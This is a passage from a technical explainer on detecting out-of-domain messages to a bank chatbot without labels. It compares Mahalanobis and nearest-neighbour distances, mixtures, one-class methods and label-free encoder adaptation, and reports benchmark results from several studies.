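The second message is nearer in plain distance but more unusual, because in-domain messages rarely differ much in the second number. If the first number reflected how formally customers write and the second reflected what they want, the Mahalanobis distance would be small for slang and large for unsupported requests, which is what the bank needs. The encoder may not separate formality from intent this cleanly, however.

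Real embeddings often have 768 numbers, so Σ has 295,296 distinct entries. The bank's 400 messages can vary in at most 399 directions, which leaves at least 369 directions with an estimated spread of zero. Σ then has no inverse, so the score is undefined. A builder can add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ or first compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions, but either fix adds a setting that affects the score.

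### When the cloud has several parts

A single Gaussian also assumes that in-domain messages form one group. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with known messages at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, this made a new message at 6 look ordinary. Three other descriptions of the known messages can avoid this mistake without labels.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest stored message, z₍ₖ₎:

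score(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, the message at 6 scores 3, while each known message is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. Researchers usually scale embeddings to length 1 first, so that the distance depends only on the angle between them. The method doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, so it is a natural first choice for a bank with 400 messages.

The choice of k matters if the stored messages include unsupported ones. Suppose two requests to raise a card limit were stored by mistake. With k = 1 or 2, the next such request will seem in-domain because its kth nearest neighbor is one of those two. With k = 3, the detector uses the distance to a different message. But if k exceeds the number of stored lost-card reports, new lost-card reports will start to seem out-of-domain.

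A Gaussian mixture describes the cloud as K Gaussians with weights π₁ to π_K that sum to one:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

score(z) = −log p(z)

The fitting procedure finds the groups without labels. With K = 2, it would find centres near 2 and 10 in the example. The message at 6 would then score 12.7, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the six known messages. The builder has to choose K, often with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours mixtures that fit the data well but penalises each added parameter. Each Gaussian needs its own centre and spread, so the shortage of messages is a bigger problem than with a single Gaussian.

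One-class methods draw a boundary instead of estimating a density. Support vector data description looks for the smallest sphere, with centre c and radius R, that contains most of the embeddings:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) × the sum of ξᵢ

subject to ‖zᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here ξᵢ measures how far message i lies outside the sphere, and the builder picks ν between 0 and 1. Raising R² by a small amount δ adds δ to the objective and subtracts δ/(νn) for each message outside. This lowers the objective as long as more than νn messages are outside, so the best sphere leaves out at most a fraction ν of all n messages. With 400 messages and ν = 0.05, that is at most 20.

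A plain sphere around the six example messages would still contain the point at 6. One-class methods therefore often replace plain comparisons between embeddings with a kernel, a similarity such as exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which lets the boundary wrap around separate groups. The one-class support vector machine uses a plane to separate the data from the origin in the kernel's transformed space, and with this kernel it is equivalent to the sphere method.

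### Twelve distances instead of one

Each layer of an encoder such as BERT produces its own embedding, so a builder has to decide which layer to use. Xu and colleagues tested each of the 12 layers in BERT and RoBERTa by giving its embeddings to a one-class support vector machine. Earlier research suggested that the lower layers mostly reflect individual words, the middle ones grammar and the upper ones meaning, so one might expect the top layer to work best.

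On the SST film reviews, BERT's top layer reached an AUROC of 92.7%, but on CLINC150 the best result was 64.6%, from the bottom layer. A builder without out-of-domain messages cannot know in advance which layer will work.

Joining all 12 embeddings would give 9,216 numbers per message and a covariance matrix with more than 42 million distinct entries. The researchers ignored correlations between layers, which reduces the problem considerably:

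1. For each layer ℓ, average the embeddings of the message's tokens to get f_ℓ(x).
2. Estimate the layer's mean c_ℓ and covariance Σ_ℓ from the in-domain messages.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance M_ℓ(x) = (f_ℓ(x) − c_ℓ)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − c_ℓ).
4. Give the 12 distances to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a weight for each layer. The anomaly score is w₁M₁(x) + … + w₁₂M₁₂(x).

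They also tried two ways of fine-tuning the encoder beforehand without labels. The first hides words in the in-domain messages and trains the encoder to fill them in, which should draw in-domain embeddings closer together. The second trains the encoder to tell in-domain messages from an equal number of sentences taken from books and Wikipedia. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | BERT, SST | BERT, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, SST | RoBERTa, CLINC150 |
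|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 92.7% | 64.6% | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Plain distance at 12 layers | 90.1% | 55.3% | 99.5% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance at 12 layers | 93.3% | 76.7% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| With hidden-word training | 93.6% | 77.8% | 99.9% | 80.1% |
| With general-text training | 97.0% | 81.2% | 99.2% | 80.5% |
| With both | 98.1% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 84.4% |

The combined score beat the best single layer, even though the researchers gave that layer an advantage by choosing it from its test results. Most of the combined score's advantage on CLINC150 comes from measuring distance in units of spread. With RoBERTa, plain distance did barely better than chance on CLINC150, and switching to Mahalanobis distance added almost 22 points. Plain distance already separated film reviews from other texts almost perfectly, so there was little left to gain there. Unsupported requests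 seem to differ from supported ones mainly in directions where supported requests vary little, like the second number in the bank example.

The general-text training also produces the classifier behind the researchers' "zero-shot" baseline, which was a much weaker detector. On CLINC150 with RoBERTa, the classifier's probabilities reached 62.1%, while distances computed from the same fine-tuned encoder reached 80.5%. The classifier learned to tell requests from book sentences, so it has little basis for rejecting an unsupported request, which is also unlike a book sentence.

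### What the distances still miss

Xu and colleagues compare the errors of three detectors on example queries from CLINC150. The detector that uses only word frequencies accepted "can you tell me who sells dixie paper plates" as in-domain because the training messages include an order for paper plates. The detector that uses a single BERT layer flagged that query but accepted a question about how to solve algebraic equations, apparently because many supported queries begin with "can you tell me how to". The detector that uses the Mahalanobis score flagged both queries.

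All three accepted "what oil is best for chicken". The dataset supports requests for recipes, and its training messages include questions about the best way to make chicken stir fry, but no intent covers the choice of oil. A similar message for the bank is "Why did the shop decline my card this morning?" If its embedding lies inside the cloud, a distance score will not flag it, however the cloud is modeled.

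Distance was also a weaker signal than likelihood on this dataset. In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reran the 12-layer Mahalanobis method with hidden-word training and compared it with the average likelihood from GPT-2 Small, a language model similar in size to BERT.

| Detector | CLINC150 AUROC | CLINC150 FPR@95 | SST AUROC |
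|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance at 12 layers | 77.5% | 65.9% | 96.8% |
| Likelihood, GPT-2 fine-tuned on in-domain text | 89.8% | 33.8% | 92.7% |
| Likelihood, same design trained only on in-domain text | 91.7% | 28.3% | 96.6% |

The researchers left out the general-text training, but including it would not have closed the gap, since BERT with both steps had reached only 82.1%. On film reviews, the distance score beat the fine-tuned GPT-2. They suggest that a pretrained language model's training data may already have included text like the OOD examples, making them easy to predict. They also describe the one-class stage as sensitive to its settings, which is a drawback for a builder who has no OOD messages to tune them with.

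### Whether the encoder needs fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts an encoder to the service but can damage what the encoder learned from general text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared a pretrained RoBERTa with copies fine-tuned in three ways, all using category labels. They scored messages by nearest-neighbour distance and per-class Mahalanobis distance.

With newsgroup posts as in-domain text, the pretrained encoder's nearest-neighbour AUROC was 100% against six of the seven OOD collections and 98.8% against the seventh, a set of film reviews. Fine-tuning made detection worse. When the OOD texts were sentence pairs from a reasoning test, the best fine-tuned detector accepted 24.8% of them at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain posts, while the pretrained encoder accepted none. Detection also tended to worsen as fine-tuning went on, so a builder who has to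 fine-tune should stop early.

Uppaal and colleagues explain this by how the embeddings cluster. A pretrained encoder places texts from each source in their own compact cluster. Fine-tuning on one source's labels splits its cluster into one group per category, and texts from other sources then land in the gaps between the groups.

These are far OOD tests, even the one with OOD queries from CLINC150, on which the pretrained encoder scored 100%. In that test, the detector had to distinguish short requests to an assistant from newsgroup posts, which is much easier than distinguishing them from other requests to the same assistant.

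The result reversed when the OOD texts came from the same source as the in-domain texts. The researchers split HuffPost news articles into two sets of categories and treated one set as OOD. FPR@95 here is the share of OOD articles that the detector accepts.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbour: AUROC (FPR@95) | Mahalanobis: AUROC (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 81.6% (84.5%) | 55.0% (93.9%) |
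| Fine-tuned with labels | 92.5% (46.5%) | 87.7% (46.7%) |

In the pretrained encoder's embeddings, the centres of the news categories were only about 3 degrees apart on average, while a typical article lay 9 degrees from the centre of its own category, so the categories overlapped almost completely. After one round of training with labels, the centres were 89 degrees apart and articles lay about 34 degrees from their own centre.

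Another test used long film reviews as in-domain text and short film-review sentences as OOD. The pretrained encoder separated them with an AUROC of 96.7% by nearest neighbour and 99.6% by Mahalanobis distance. These high figures can mislead, because a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative could reasonably serve both sets. Distance scores therefore share the likelihood score's tendency to reject unusual styles.

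Whether a pretrained encoder is enough depends on the OOD messages. The bank could use one as it is to detect "how are my sports teams doing". To detect "open a joint account", it would need an encoder that spreads banking requests further apart, and every kind of fine-tuning in this study used labels to achieve that. Xu and colleagues' two label-free steps helped on CLINC150, but by less than six points with RoBERTa.

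### The embedding matters more than the detector

Xiao and Fan (2026), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, measured how much the large improvements in encoders since BERT help detection. They built 33 embeddings from GloVe (an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers), BERT, versions of Llama and Mistral, and OpenAI's embedding models. They tested each embedding with ten detectors, including nearest neighbours and the one-class support vector machine, on 12 tasks made from 8 text collections, training only on in-domain text.

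The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten detectors for some of these tasks, first with BERT embeddings and then with the best of the 33.

| In-domain text | OOD text | BERT | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries of one kind (five tasks) | Four other kinds | 82–86% | 91–98% |
| Reuters news on earnings and acquisitions | Other Reuters news | 80% | 92% |
| Posts from 19 newsgroups | Posts offering things for sale | 55% | 72% |
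| Positive film-review sentences | Negative ones | 54% | 72% |
| Abstracts in psychology | Abstracts in six other fields | 48% | 67% |
| Positive long film reviews | Negative ones | 45% | 56% |

In most of these tasks the OOD and in-domain texts come from the same collection, and in none are they as far apart as film reviews and image captions. The Wikipedia and Reuters tasks separate clearly different subjects. The film-review tasks are near OOD, with the same subject and style but the opposite opinion, and detectors did worst on the long reviews. The newsgroup and psychology results are a reason not to rely on subject alone. When the in-domain text is very varied, as with 19 newsgroups, its points cover much of the space and leave little room for OOD text to fall outside them.

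The film-review sentences come from SST, the dataset on which Xu and colleagues reached 99.8%. Such sentences are thus easy to separate from text on other subjects but hard to separate by opinion, even with much newer embeddings. Distance detects the differences that the encoder represents most strongly, regardless of which ones the builder cares about.

The choice among the better detectors made less difference. With the best embedding for each task, the average AUROC was 90.7% for nearest neighbours, 89.7% for the one-class support vector machine and 89.5% for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses embeddings and flags those it can't rebuild accurately. Deep detectors had no advantage over the best simple ones, and some simple detectors were clearly worse. One that examines each number in the embedding separately reached only 81.0%.

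The nearest-neighbour figure of 90.7% depends on hindsight, because Xiao and Fan chose the embedding for each task by its test results. Across all 33 embeddings, the nearest-neighbour average was 77.7%. No embedding was best on every task, so a bank would have to collect some unsupported requests to find out which one suits its messages. Models trained further to place related sentences close together usually ranked highest, so they are a sensible default.

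One comparison suggests that relying on distance limits detection, at least for opinions. The researchers gave a Mistral model 100 in-domain texts and asked it to rate how abnormal new texts were, from 0 to 1. On the film-review sentences, its ratings scored 82.1%, while nearest neighbours on Mistral embeddings scored 53.7%. The model could recognise a change of opinion that hardly affected the distances. But across all 12 tasks, the ratings averaged 55.9%, compared with 79.2% for nearest neighbours.

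### What averaging hides

An encoder produces one embedding per token, and most of these detectors average the token embeddings into one embedding per message. The average can discard what makes a message unusual. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with two-token messages. In-domain messages have one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and OOD messages have one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can separate them.

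Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one, known as attention pooling. A learned vector w, called a query, determines how much each token counts:

weight of token s = exp(β w·z_s) / the sum of exp(β w·z_t) over all tokens t

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products w·z for an in-domain message are 2 and −2, so its tokens get weights of 98% and 2%. Their weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with w is 1.93. For an OOD message, both products are 0, so each token gets a weight of 50% and the result is 0. The detector computes the same quantity from all the in-domain tokens pooled together, which again gives 1.93. A message's score is the squared difference between its own value and the pooled value, so the in-domain message scores 0 and the OOD message scores 3.7.

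The full method adds up these squared differences over many queries. Training adjusts the queries so that in-domain messages score low, and an extra term keeps the queries from shrinking to zero. If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight. If there are also as many queries as embedding dimensions, the score is again the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on systems that do not classify text, starting with a model trained to summarise BBC articles. The OOD texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain texts, the new method accepted 4.7% of the OOD texts on average, compared with 27.8% for the next-best method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance on plain averages.

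Most of that gain came from the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the share accepted fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. These articles resemble BBC news in subject and general style, so the improvement is on OOD texts fairly close to the domain. Flagging them is useful because earlier researchers found that such a summariser often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

The second system translated English into French, and the OOD texts included software manuals, medical documents, and other news. The method reduced the share of OOD texts accepted from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still missed most of them. It accepted 94% of one set of news articles.

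None of these texts are requests to an assistant, and the researchers trained on 100,000 of them with about as many parameters as a full covariance matrix. A bank with 400 short messages would probably gain less. Xiao and Fan found that the embedding of a marker at the end of the text usually worked better than an average over all tokens. This simpler result may carry over more easily, and a builder can try both with little effort.

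### Modelling only acceptable prompts

*Trust the Typical* applies distance scores to safety. The researchers take about 40,000 acceptable prompts from public collections of assistant instructions and flag any prompt that lies far from them, instead of training a filter on harmful prompts. The builder of a bank assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale, since they can list what it should handle but not everything else.

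Their first experiment repeats the bank's two-dimensional example with real text. On 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, plain distance from the centre gave an AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 94.4% for Mahalanobis distance.

They also show that safe embeddings form a hollow shell around their average. If an embedding has 1,024 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, its distance from the average is about √1024 = 32, and almost every embedding falls within 2 of 32. A rule that flags only large distances would accept an embedding at distance 16. The same problem gave bland images a high likelihood in the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. A builder who uses the Mahalanobis distance can avoid it by also flagging unusually small distances.

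Ganguly and colleagues themselves use neighbours. Around each stored prompt they draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest stored neighbour, and they draw a similar ball around each new prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. Four numbers then describe the new prompt:

- whether it falls inside any stored prompt's ball
- how many such balls contain it, scaled by k and the number of stored prompts
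- what share of stored prompts fall inside its own ball
- whether at least one does

Three encoders give 12 numbers in all. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted only to acceptable prompts, turns them into a score. This method resembles the 12-layer Mahalanobis method, but uses encoders and neighbour counts instead of layers and distances.

On six collections of toxic and hateful text, the one-class version reached AUROCs of 96% to 99%. When it caught 95% of the toxic prompts, it falsely flagged between 2% and 19% of acceptable ones. These are mostly far OOD tests, because insulting social media posts differ from instructions to an assistant in style and purpose as well as in harmfulness. XSTest, whose harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones, was a harder test. The AUROC was 58% for the one-class version and 68% for the mixture, and both falsely flagged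 more than 80% of acceptable prompts. Several filters trained on harmful examples did better, with AUROCs of around 80%.

The bank should expect a similar pattern, with good results on abuse and sports chatter and poor results on unsupported card requests. Its results might also be somewhat worse than these figures, because two of the four numbers depend on the other prompts under test. When a batch contains many toxic posts, they are one another's neighbours, so their balls contain few stored prompts. A chatbot that scores each message as it arrives has no such batch, so its builder would have to compare the message with recent traffic or drop those two numbers.

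With 500 acceptable prompts, the one-class version had a high AUROC on most of the benchmarks, and with 1,000 it reached about 90%. A bank of 400 messages is close to that range, which is encouraging, at least for detecting far OOD messages.

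## Adapting the encoder without labels

A pretrained encoder places requests on the same subject close together, so distance scores are poor at detecting near OOD messages. Uppaal and colleagues spread news categories apart by fine-tuning, but this required labels. Jin and colleagues seek a similar effect with unlabelled text by clustering the messages and training the encoder on the clusters as if they were rough labels.

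### Why one class leaves a loose boundary

One-class detectors treat all in-domain text as a single category and draw one boundary around it. Jin and colleagues found that this worked poorly on their data because the category contained several intents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's balance requests fill a disc of radius 1 in a two-dimensional embedding, and its card-freeze requests fill another disc of the same size whose centre is 8 away. The smallest circle that covers both has a radius of 5, so its area is 25 times that of one disc. Known messages fill 8% of the circle, and a detector that accepts everything inside it also accepts any message that lands in the other 92%. This share shrinks as the embedding gains dimensions. With the same radii and distance in ten dimensions, known messages fill about one part in five million of the accepted space.

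A Gaussian mixture or a nearest-neighbour score can account for separate groups of messages only if the encoder maps those groups to separate regions. The training described below is meant to produce this separation.

### From k-means to soft assignments

Jin and colleagues start with a DistilBERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned on sentence pairs. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT with about 66 million parameters. They average a message's token embeddings in the last layer to get its embedding eᵢ.

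The first step is k-means clustering. It picks K centres, assigns each message to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Training then adjusts the resulting centres, μ₁ to μ_K, along with the encoder.

Each message then gets a share in every cluster instead of a single assignment. If d_ik is the distance from eᵢ to μ_k, the share of cluster k is

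q_ik = (1 + d_ik²/α)^(−(α+1)/2) / the sum of (1 + d_ij²/α)^(−(α+1)/2) over all clusters j

Jin and colleagues set α to 1, which reduces the formula to

q_ik = [1 / (1 + d_ik²)] / the sum of 1 / (1 + d_ij²) over all clusters j

Suppose K is 2 and a message's squared distances from the two centres are 2 and 6. The two terms are 1/3 and 1/7, so the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which falls off slowly with distance. A rule based on exp(−d²) would give the nearer cluster 98%, leaving little uncertainty for training to reduce.

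### Sharpening the assignments

With no true assignments to compare against, the method builds a target from its own shares. Let f_k be the total share of cluster k over the M messages in the current training batch. The target is

p_ik = (q_ik² / f_k) / the sum of (q_ij² / f_j) over all clusters j

Squaring widens the gap between large shares and small ones. If the two clusters are the same size, f₁ and f₂ cancel, and shares of 0.7 and 0.3 become

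0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84 and 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.16

Dividing by f_k stops a large cluster from absorbing the small ones. If the first cluster's total were four times the second's, the same message would get targets of 0.58 and 0.42, so training would move it slightly towards the smaller cluster. For the bank, this could stop the large cluster of balance requests from absorbing the rare lost-card reports.

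The loss for a message is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match:

ℓᵢ = the sum of p_ik × log(p_ik / q_ik) over all clusters k

L_cluster = the average of ℓᵢ over the M messages in the batch

For shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and targets of 0.84 and 0.16, the loss is about 0.06. Training lowers it by moving the message's embedding and the centres so that the shares approach the target. The next target is sharper still. A message exactly halfway between two equal clusters has shares and targets of 0.5, so its loss is zero and does not move it toward either cluster.

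Because the target comes from the model's own guesses, training reinforces whatever grouping k-means found. If the encoder separates the bank's messages mainly by whether the customer is polite or curt, the clusters may well follow tone, and sharpening will make the encoder more sensitive to it. This is a milder form of label blindness. The method depends on the pretrained encoder already separating requests at least roughly by what they ask for.

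### Two copies of every message

Jin and colleagues add a second, contrastive loss, which they say stabilises and improves the clustering. It trains the encoder to place two versions of the same text close together and different texts further apart. The two versions come from dropout, a standard training technique that switches off some of the network's internal values at random on each pass, so encoding "freeze my card" twice gives two slightly different embeddings.

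Earlier work that Jin and colleagues follow found that this works better than more elaborate methods, such as replacing words or translating the text into another language and back. It also seems safer for a bank, since replacing one word can turn "freeze my card" into "unfreeze my card", and the encoder would then learn to treat the two as equivalent.

A batch of M messages gives 2M copies. A small two-layer network g turns each embedding into a vector z, and sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If zᵢ′ is the other copy of zᵢ, the loss is

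ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / the sum of exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) over the other 2M − 1 copies j ]

L_CL = the average of ℓᵢ over all 2M copies

The temperature τ, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, is 0.5. In a batch of two messages, if the copies of the first have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and the copies of the second each have a similarity of 0.7 to the first, the loss is 0.85. If training lowers the 0.7 similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34.

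The loss pushes apart all different messages, including those with the same intent. If "stop my card" and "block my Visa" appear in one batch, the contrastive loss separates them while the clustering loss pulls them together. The full objective balances the two with a weight γ:

L = L_cluster + γ × L_CL

The best γ was 0.1 on SNIPS, 1 on ROSTD and StackOverflow, and 4 on SearchSnippets. Finding these values required OOD messages.

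After training, they embed every in-domain message with the adapted encoder, fit a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings and score each new message by its density under the mixture. They also tried a one-class support vector machine and kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known message, but the Gaussian mixture was consistently better.

### Results on four datasets

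The training sets ranged from about 9,200 messages for SearchSnippets to 30,500 for ROSTD. The next table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets. Results for every dataset except ROSTD are averaged over five random choices of OOD classes. Hidden-word training is the step Xu and colleagues used. The last column shows whichever of two label-based detectors had the higher AUROC. One fine-tunes DistilBERT on labelled messages and the other fine-tunes the much larger RoBERTa, and both score by Mahalanobis distance.

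| Test set | Untouched encoder | Hidden-word training | Clustering and contrastive | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.77% (0.7%) | 99.29% (3.0%) | 99.73% (0.7%) | 99.80% (0.5%) |
| SNIPS | 94.09% (17.8%) | 94.76% (21.5%) | 97.56% (8.5%) | 98.30% (7.1%) |
| StackOverflow | 73.07% (76.5%) | 78.59% (64.1%) | 83.65% (36.8%) | 92.00% (20.0%) |
| SearchSnippets | 82.93% (61.8%) | 84.32% (62.5%) | 94.70% (22.4%) | 97.26% (14.6%) |

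On ROSTD, the unadapted encoder did slightly better than the adapted one, though the difference in false rejections is about two messages out of 8,621. Adaptation adds almost nothing when the OOD messages are this easy to detect. On SearchSnippets, however, it cut false rejections from 62% to 22%.

*Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, identifies the encoder used for each baseline. The results without domain adaptation for ROSTD, SNIPS and SearchSnippets come from a version of RoBERTa with about 355 million parameters, which had already been trained contrastively on general sentence pairs. On SNIPS and SearchSnippets, adapting a small encoder to the domain therefore helped more than switching to one five times its size.

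Encoder size also explains part of the remaining gap to the label-based detectors. DistilBERT trained with labels reached 97.93% on SNIPS and 95.09% on SearchSnippets, about 0.4 points above the label-free version. On ROSTD, it reached 99.61%, slightly below the label-free version. On these three datasets, the clusters were nearly as useful as labels for training the small encoder.

StackOverflow is the exception, with a gap of more than eight points that did not change with a larger encoder. Jin and colleagues note that the best clustering algorithm in earlier work assigned only 51% of the dataset's titles to the right topic, so the substitute labels are probably wrong about half the time.

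The StackOverflow gain looks smaller still on a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which tracks what share of the flagged messages are really OOD as the detector flags more of them. The adapted encoder scored 62.2%, the same as hidden-word training, while the label-based detector scored 78.4%. Adaptation therefore helped mainly with the OOD messages that are hardest to catch, which determine FPR@95, and a bank that wanted to flag only the most obviously foreign messages would have gained little.

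### What each loss contributes

To see what each loss contributes, Jin and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Test set | Both losses | Contrastive only | Clustering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.73% (0.7%) | 97.78% (9.6%) | 98.88% (4.9%) |
| SNIPS | 97.56% (8.5%) | 84.54% (43.6%) | 97.17% (15.8%) |
| StackOverflow | 83.65% (36.8%) | 70.99% (78.4%) | 50.79% (90.8%) |
| SearchSnippets | 94.70% (22.4%) | 88.09% (41.1%) | 78.95% (65.1%) |

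With clustering alone, which is half of the method, the StackOverflow detector did no better than chance, with a standard deviation of 13 points between splits. The unadapted encoder reached 73% on the same data. Across the table, training with a single loss gave a lower AUROC than the best unadapted encoder in six of eight cases, although on three datasets the comparison favours the unadapted encoder because it was the larger RoBERTa.

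Jin and colleagues' maps of the embeddings suggest why. They used t-SNE, which reduces long embeddings to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Clustering alone produced tight clumps, and on SearchSnippets some of these mixed in-domain and OOD messages. Because the training has no OOD messages, the encoder can learn to send any text to the nearest clump. Contrastive learning alone spread the messages evenly, which moved some OOD ones further away but did not form clear groups. On SNIPS, where the five in-domain intents are distinct and so easier to cluster from the start, spreading the messages was harmful and nearly all the improvement came from clustering.

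A builder can't tell from unlabelled text which of these cases applies. Training with both losses is the safer choice, but the comparison should always include the untouched encoder, since a badly balanced objective can give worse results than no adaptation.

### More clusters than categories

The number of clusters K that worked best was not the number of categories:

| | ROSTD | SNIPS | StackOverflow | SearchSnippets |
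|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best K | 14 | 6 | 17 | 30 |
| In-domain categories | 12 | 5 | 13 or 14 | 6 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the method learns the distribution of the in-domain text instead of rediscovering its classes. This fits the detector's task, which never requires naming a message's category. Setting K too high is also plausibly less harmful than setting it too low. If K is too high, one intent occupies two neighbouring clusters and the detector still accepts both. If K is too low, training pulls two different intents towards one centre, along with any unsupported requests that lie between them. Broad topics like those in SearchSnippets may also each contain several natural groups, in which case 30 clusters would follow the text more closely than six.

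The best K in each column exceeds the number of categories, which supports this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Jin and colleagues chose K by its score on validation sets that included OOD messages and reported only the best value, so 30 may have been barely better than 10. For the bank's four actions, a sensible starting K is somewhat above four, perhaps six or eight.

### One Gaussian after all that clustering

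The second puzzle is that a single Gaussian worked best in the density step, even though Jin and colleagues had trained the encoder to form up to 30 clusters. This seems to bring back the loose boundary that the training was supposed to remove. The t-SNE maps make the result stranger, because they show the OOD messages in the middle with the in-domain clusters around them. A Gaussian is densest in the middle, so if the maps were accurate, the detector would rate OOD messages as the most familiar.

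Jin and colleagues don't explain this, and what follows is inference. Thirty cluster centres differ in at most 29 directions, while a DistilBERT embedding has 768 dimensions. If training makes the clusters compact, in-domain messages vary a lot along those directions and very little along the rest. The fitted Gaussian is then shaped like a thin sheet that contains all the clusters.

Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, with balance requests centred at (−3, 0), card requests centred at (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has a standard deviation of about 3 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. A card request at (3, 0) therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1 from the centre, while an OOD message at (0, 0.5) has a distance of 5 because in-domain messages vary so little in the second number. An OOD message at (0,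 0) would look ordinary, so the single Gaussian works only if OOD messages differ in directions where in-domain messages barely vary. A two-dimensional map would not show whether they do, because it flattens the hundreds of directions in which they could differ.

The amount of data is probably another reason. If each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix, it needs at least 769 messages for a full-rank estimate in 768 dimensions. With the best number of clusters, each cluster has an average of about 590 training messages on StackOverflow and 305 on SearchSnippets, whereas a single Gaussian can use all the training messages.

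A builder can check this explanation by scoring the same adapted embeddings with nearest neighbours, which would reject the message at (0, 0). If the two scores disagree often, some messages are falling between the clusters.

### Later ways to adapt without labels

*Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (Chen, Gui and Fan, 2023) addresses the conflict between this method's two losses. Its contrastive loss treats a message's altered copy, the other messages in its cluster and the cluster's centre as matches. The loss would then pull "Stop my card" and "block my Visa" closer together if the clustering had put them in the same cluster. The idea isn't specific to text, and a builder would have to test whether it helps with short messages.

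Wu and colleagues object that Jin and colleagues' method requires knowing the number of categories in advance. That overstates it, since K need not match the categories, but a builder does have to choose K somehow. Their own method avoids clusters altogether:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained GPT-2 on the in-domain text. This is the teacher.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights, so that it has never seen any other text.
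3. Train the student on the in-domain text to reproduce the teacher's next-word probabilities, and to match the numbers in the teacher's internal layers.
4. Score a new message by its average likelihood under the student.

The student should learn some of the teacher's general ability to recognize related texts, but not its familiarity with text from outside the domain. On CLINC150, the student reached an AUROC of 92.5%, almost three points above the teacher but less than one point above a model trained from scratch without a teacher. That second gain is small for a method that requires training two models. On the SST film reviews, the student reached 98.0%, about five points above the teacher and 1.4 above the model trained from scratch. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran the clustering method on CLINC150, it scored 90.2%, so the two approaches perform similarly, though the data splits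 may differ.

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, offer the most relevant evidence for a bank. They adapt one encoder by denoising: they delete or mask words in unlabelled messages and train the encoder to give the damaged copy nearly the same embedding as the original. They then freeze it, pair it with a general-purpose encoder and train a classifier on top. The adaptation needs no labels, but the classifier needs intent labels and artificial OOD examples.

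The test used BANKING77 with half the intents held out as OOD. The score is F1 on the OOD class, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of OOD messages caught. The system scored 92.9% with an encoder adapted to CLINC150, 84.6% with one adapted to questions about the Ubuntu operating system, and 78.8% with a generic encoder. None of the adaptation text came from BANKING77, but CLINC150 contains short requests to an assistant, some of them about banking, and that resemblance seems to have been enough. However, 1,200 of the OOD test messages also came from CLINC150, so the encoder had already adapted to their style, which may have made them easier to recognise.

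Newer methods use a large language model to improve the embeddings without training anything. In *LUMI* (Lin, Hasibi and Verberne, 2025), the model writes a short label for each message after seeing its ten nearest neighbours, then picks any of the neighbours' labels that also fit. The method averages the embeddings of those labels with the message's own embedding, then averages each message with others in proportion to how many labels they share. Averaging several labels reduces the effect of random error in any one of them, and the refinement doesn't require choosing K.

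Lin and colleagues tested the result on clustering, not OOD detection. With a small encoder and the Gemma model, the share of CLINC150 messages in the right cluster rose from 74% to 87%. On BANKING77 it rose only from 61% to 65%. The generated labels there were too coarse, each covering 1.7 true intents on average. "Card top up issue", for example, covered both automatic top-ups and pending ones. A bank whose list includes "freeze a card" but not "unfreeze a card" would face the same problem. The method would also need calls to the language model for every incoming message, and a builder willing to pay for those could instead ask the model whether the assistant supports the request.

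### Whether strong embeddings have made the step unnecessary

Adapting the encoder is largely unnecessary for detecting far OOD messages. In 2021, the unadapted encoder matched the adapted one on ROSTD, and Uppaal and colleagues found that a pretrained RoBERTa perfectly separated newsgroup posts from most other collections.

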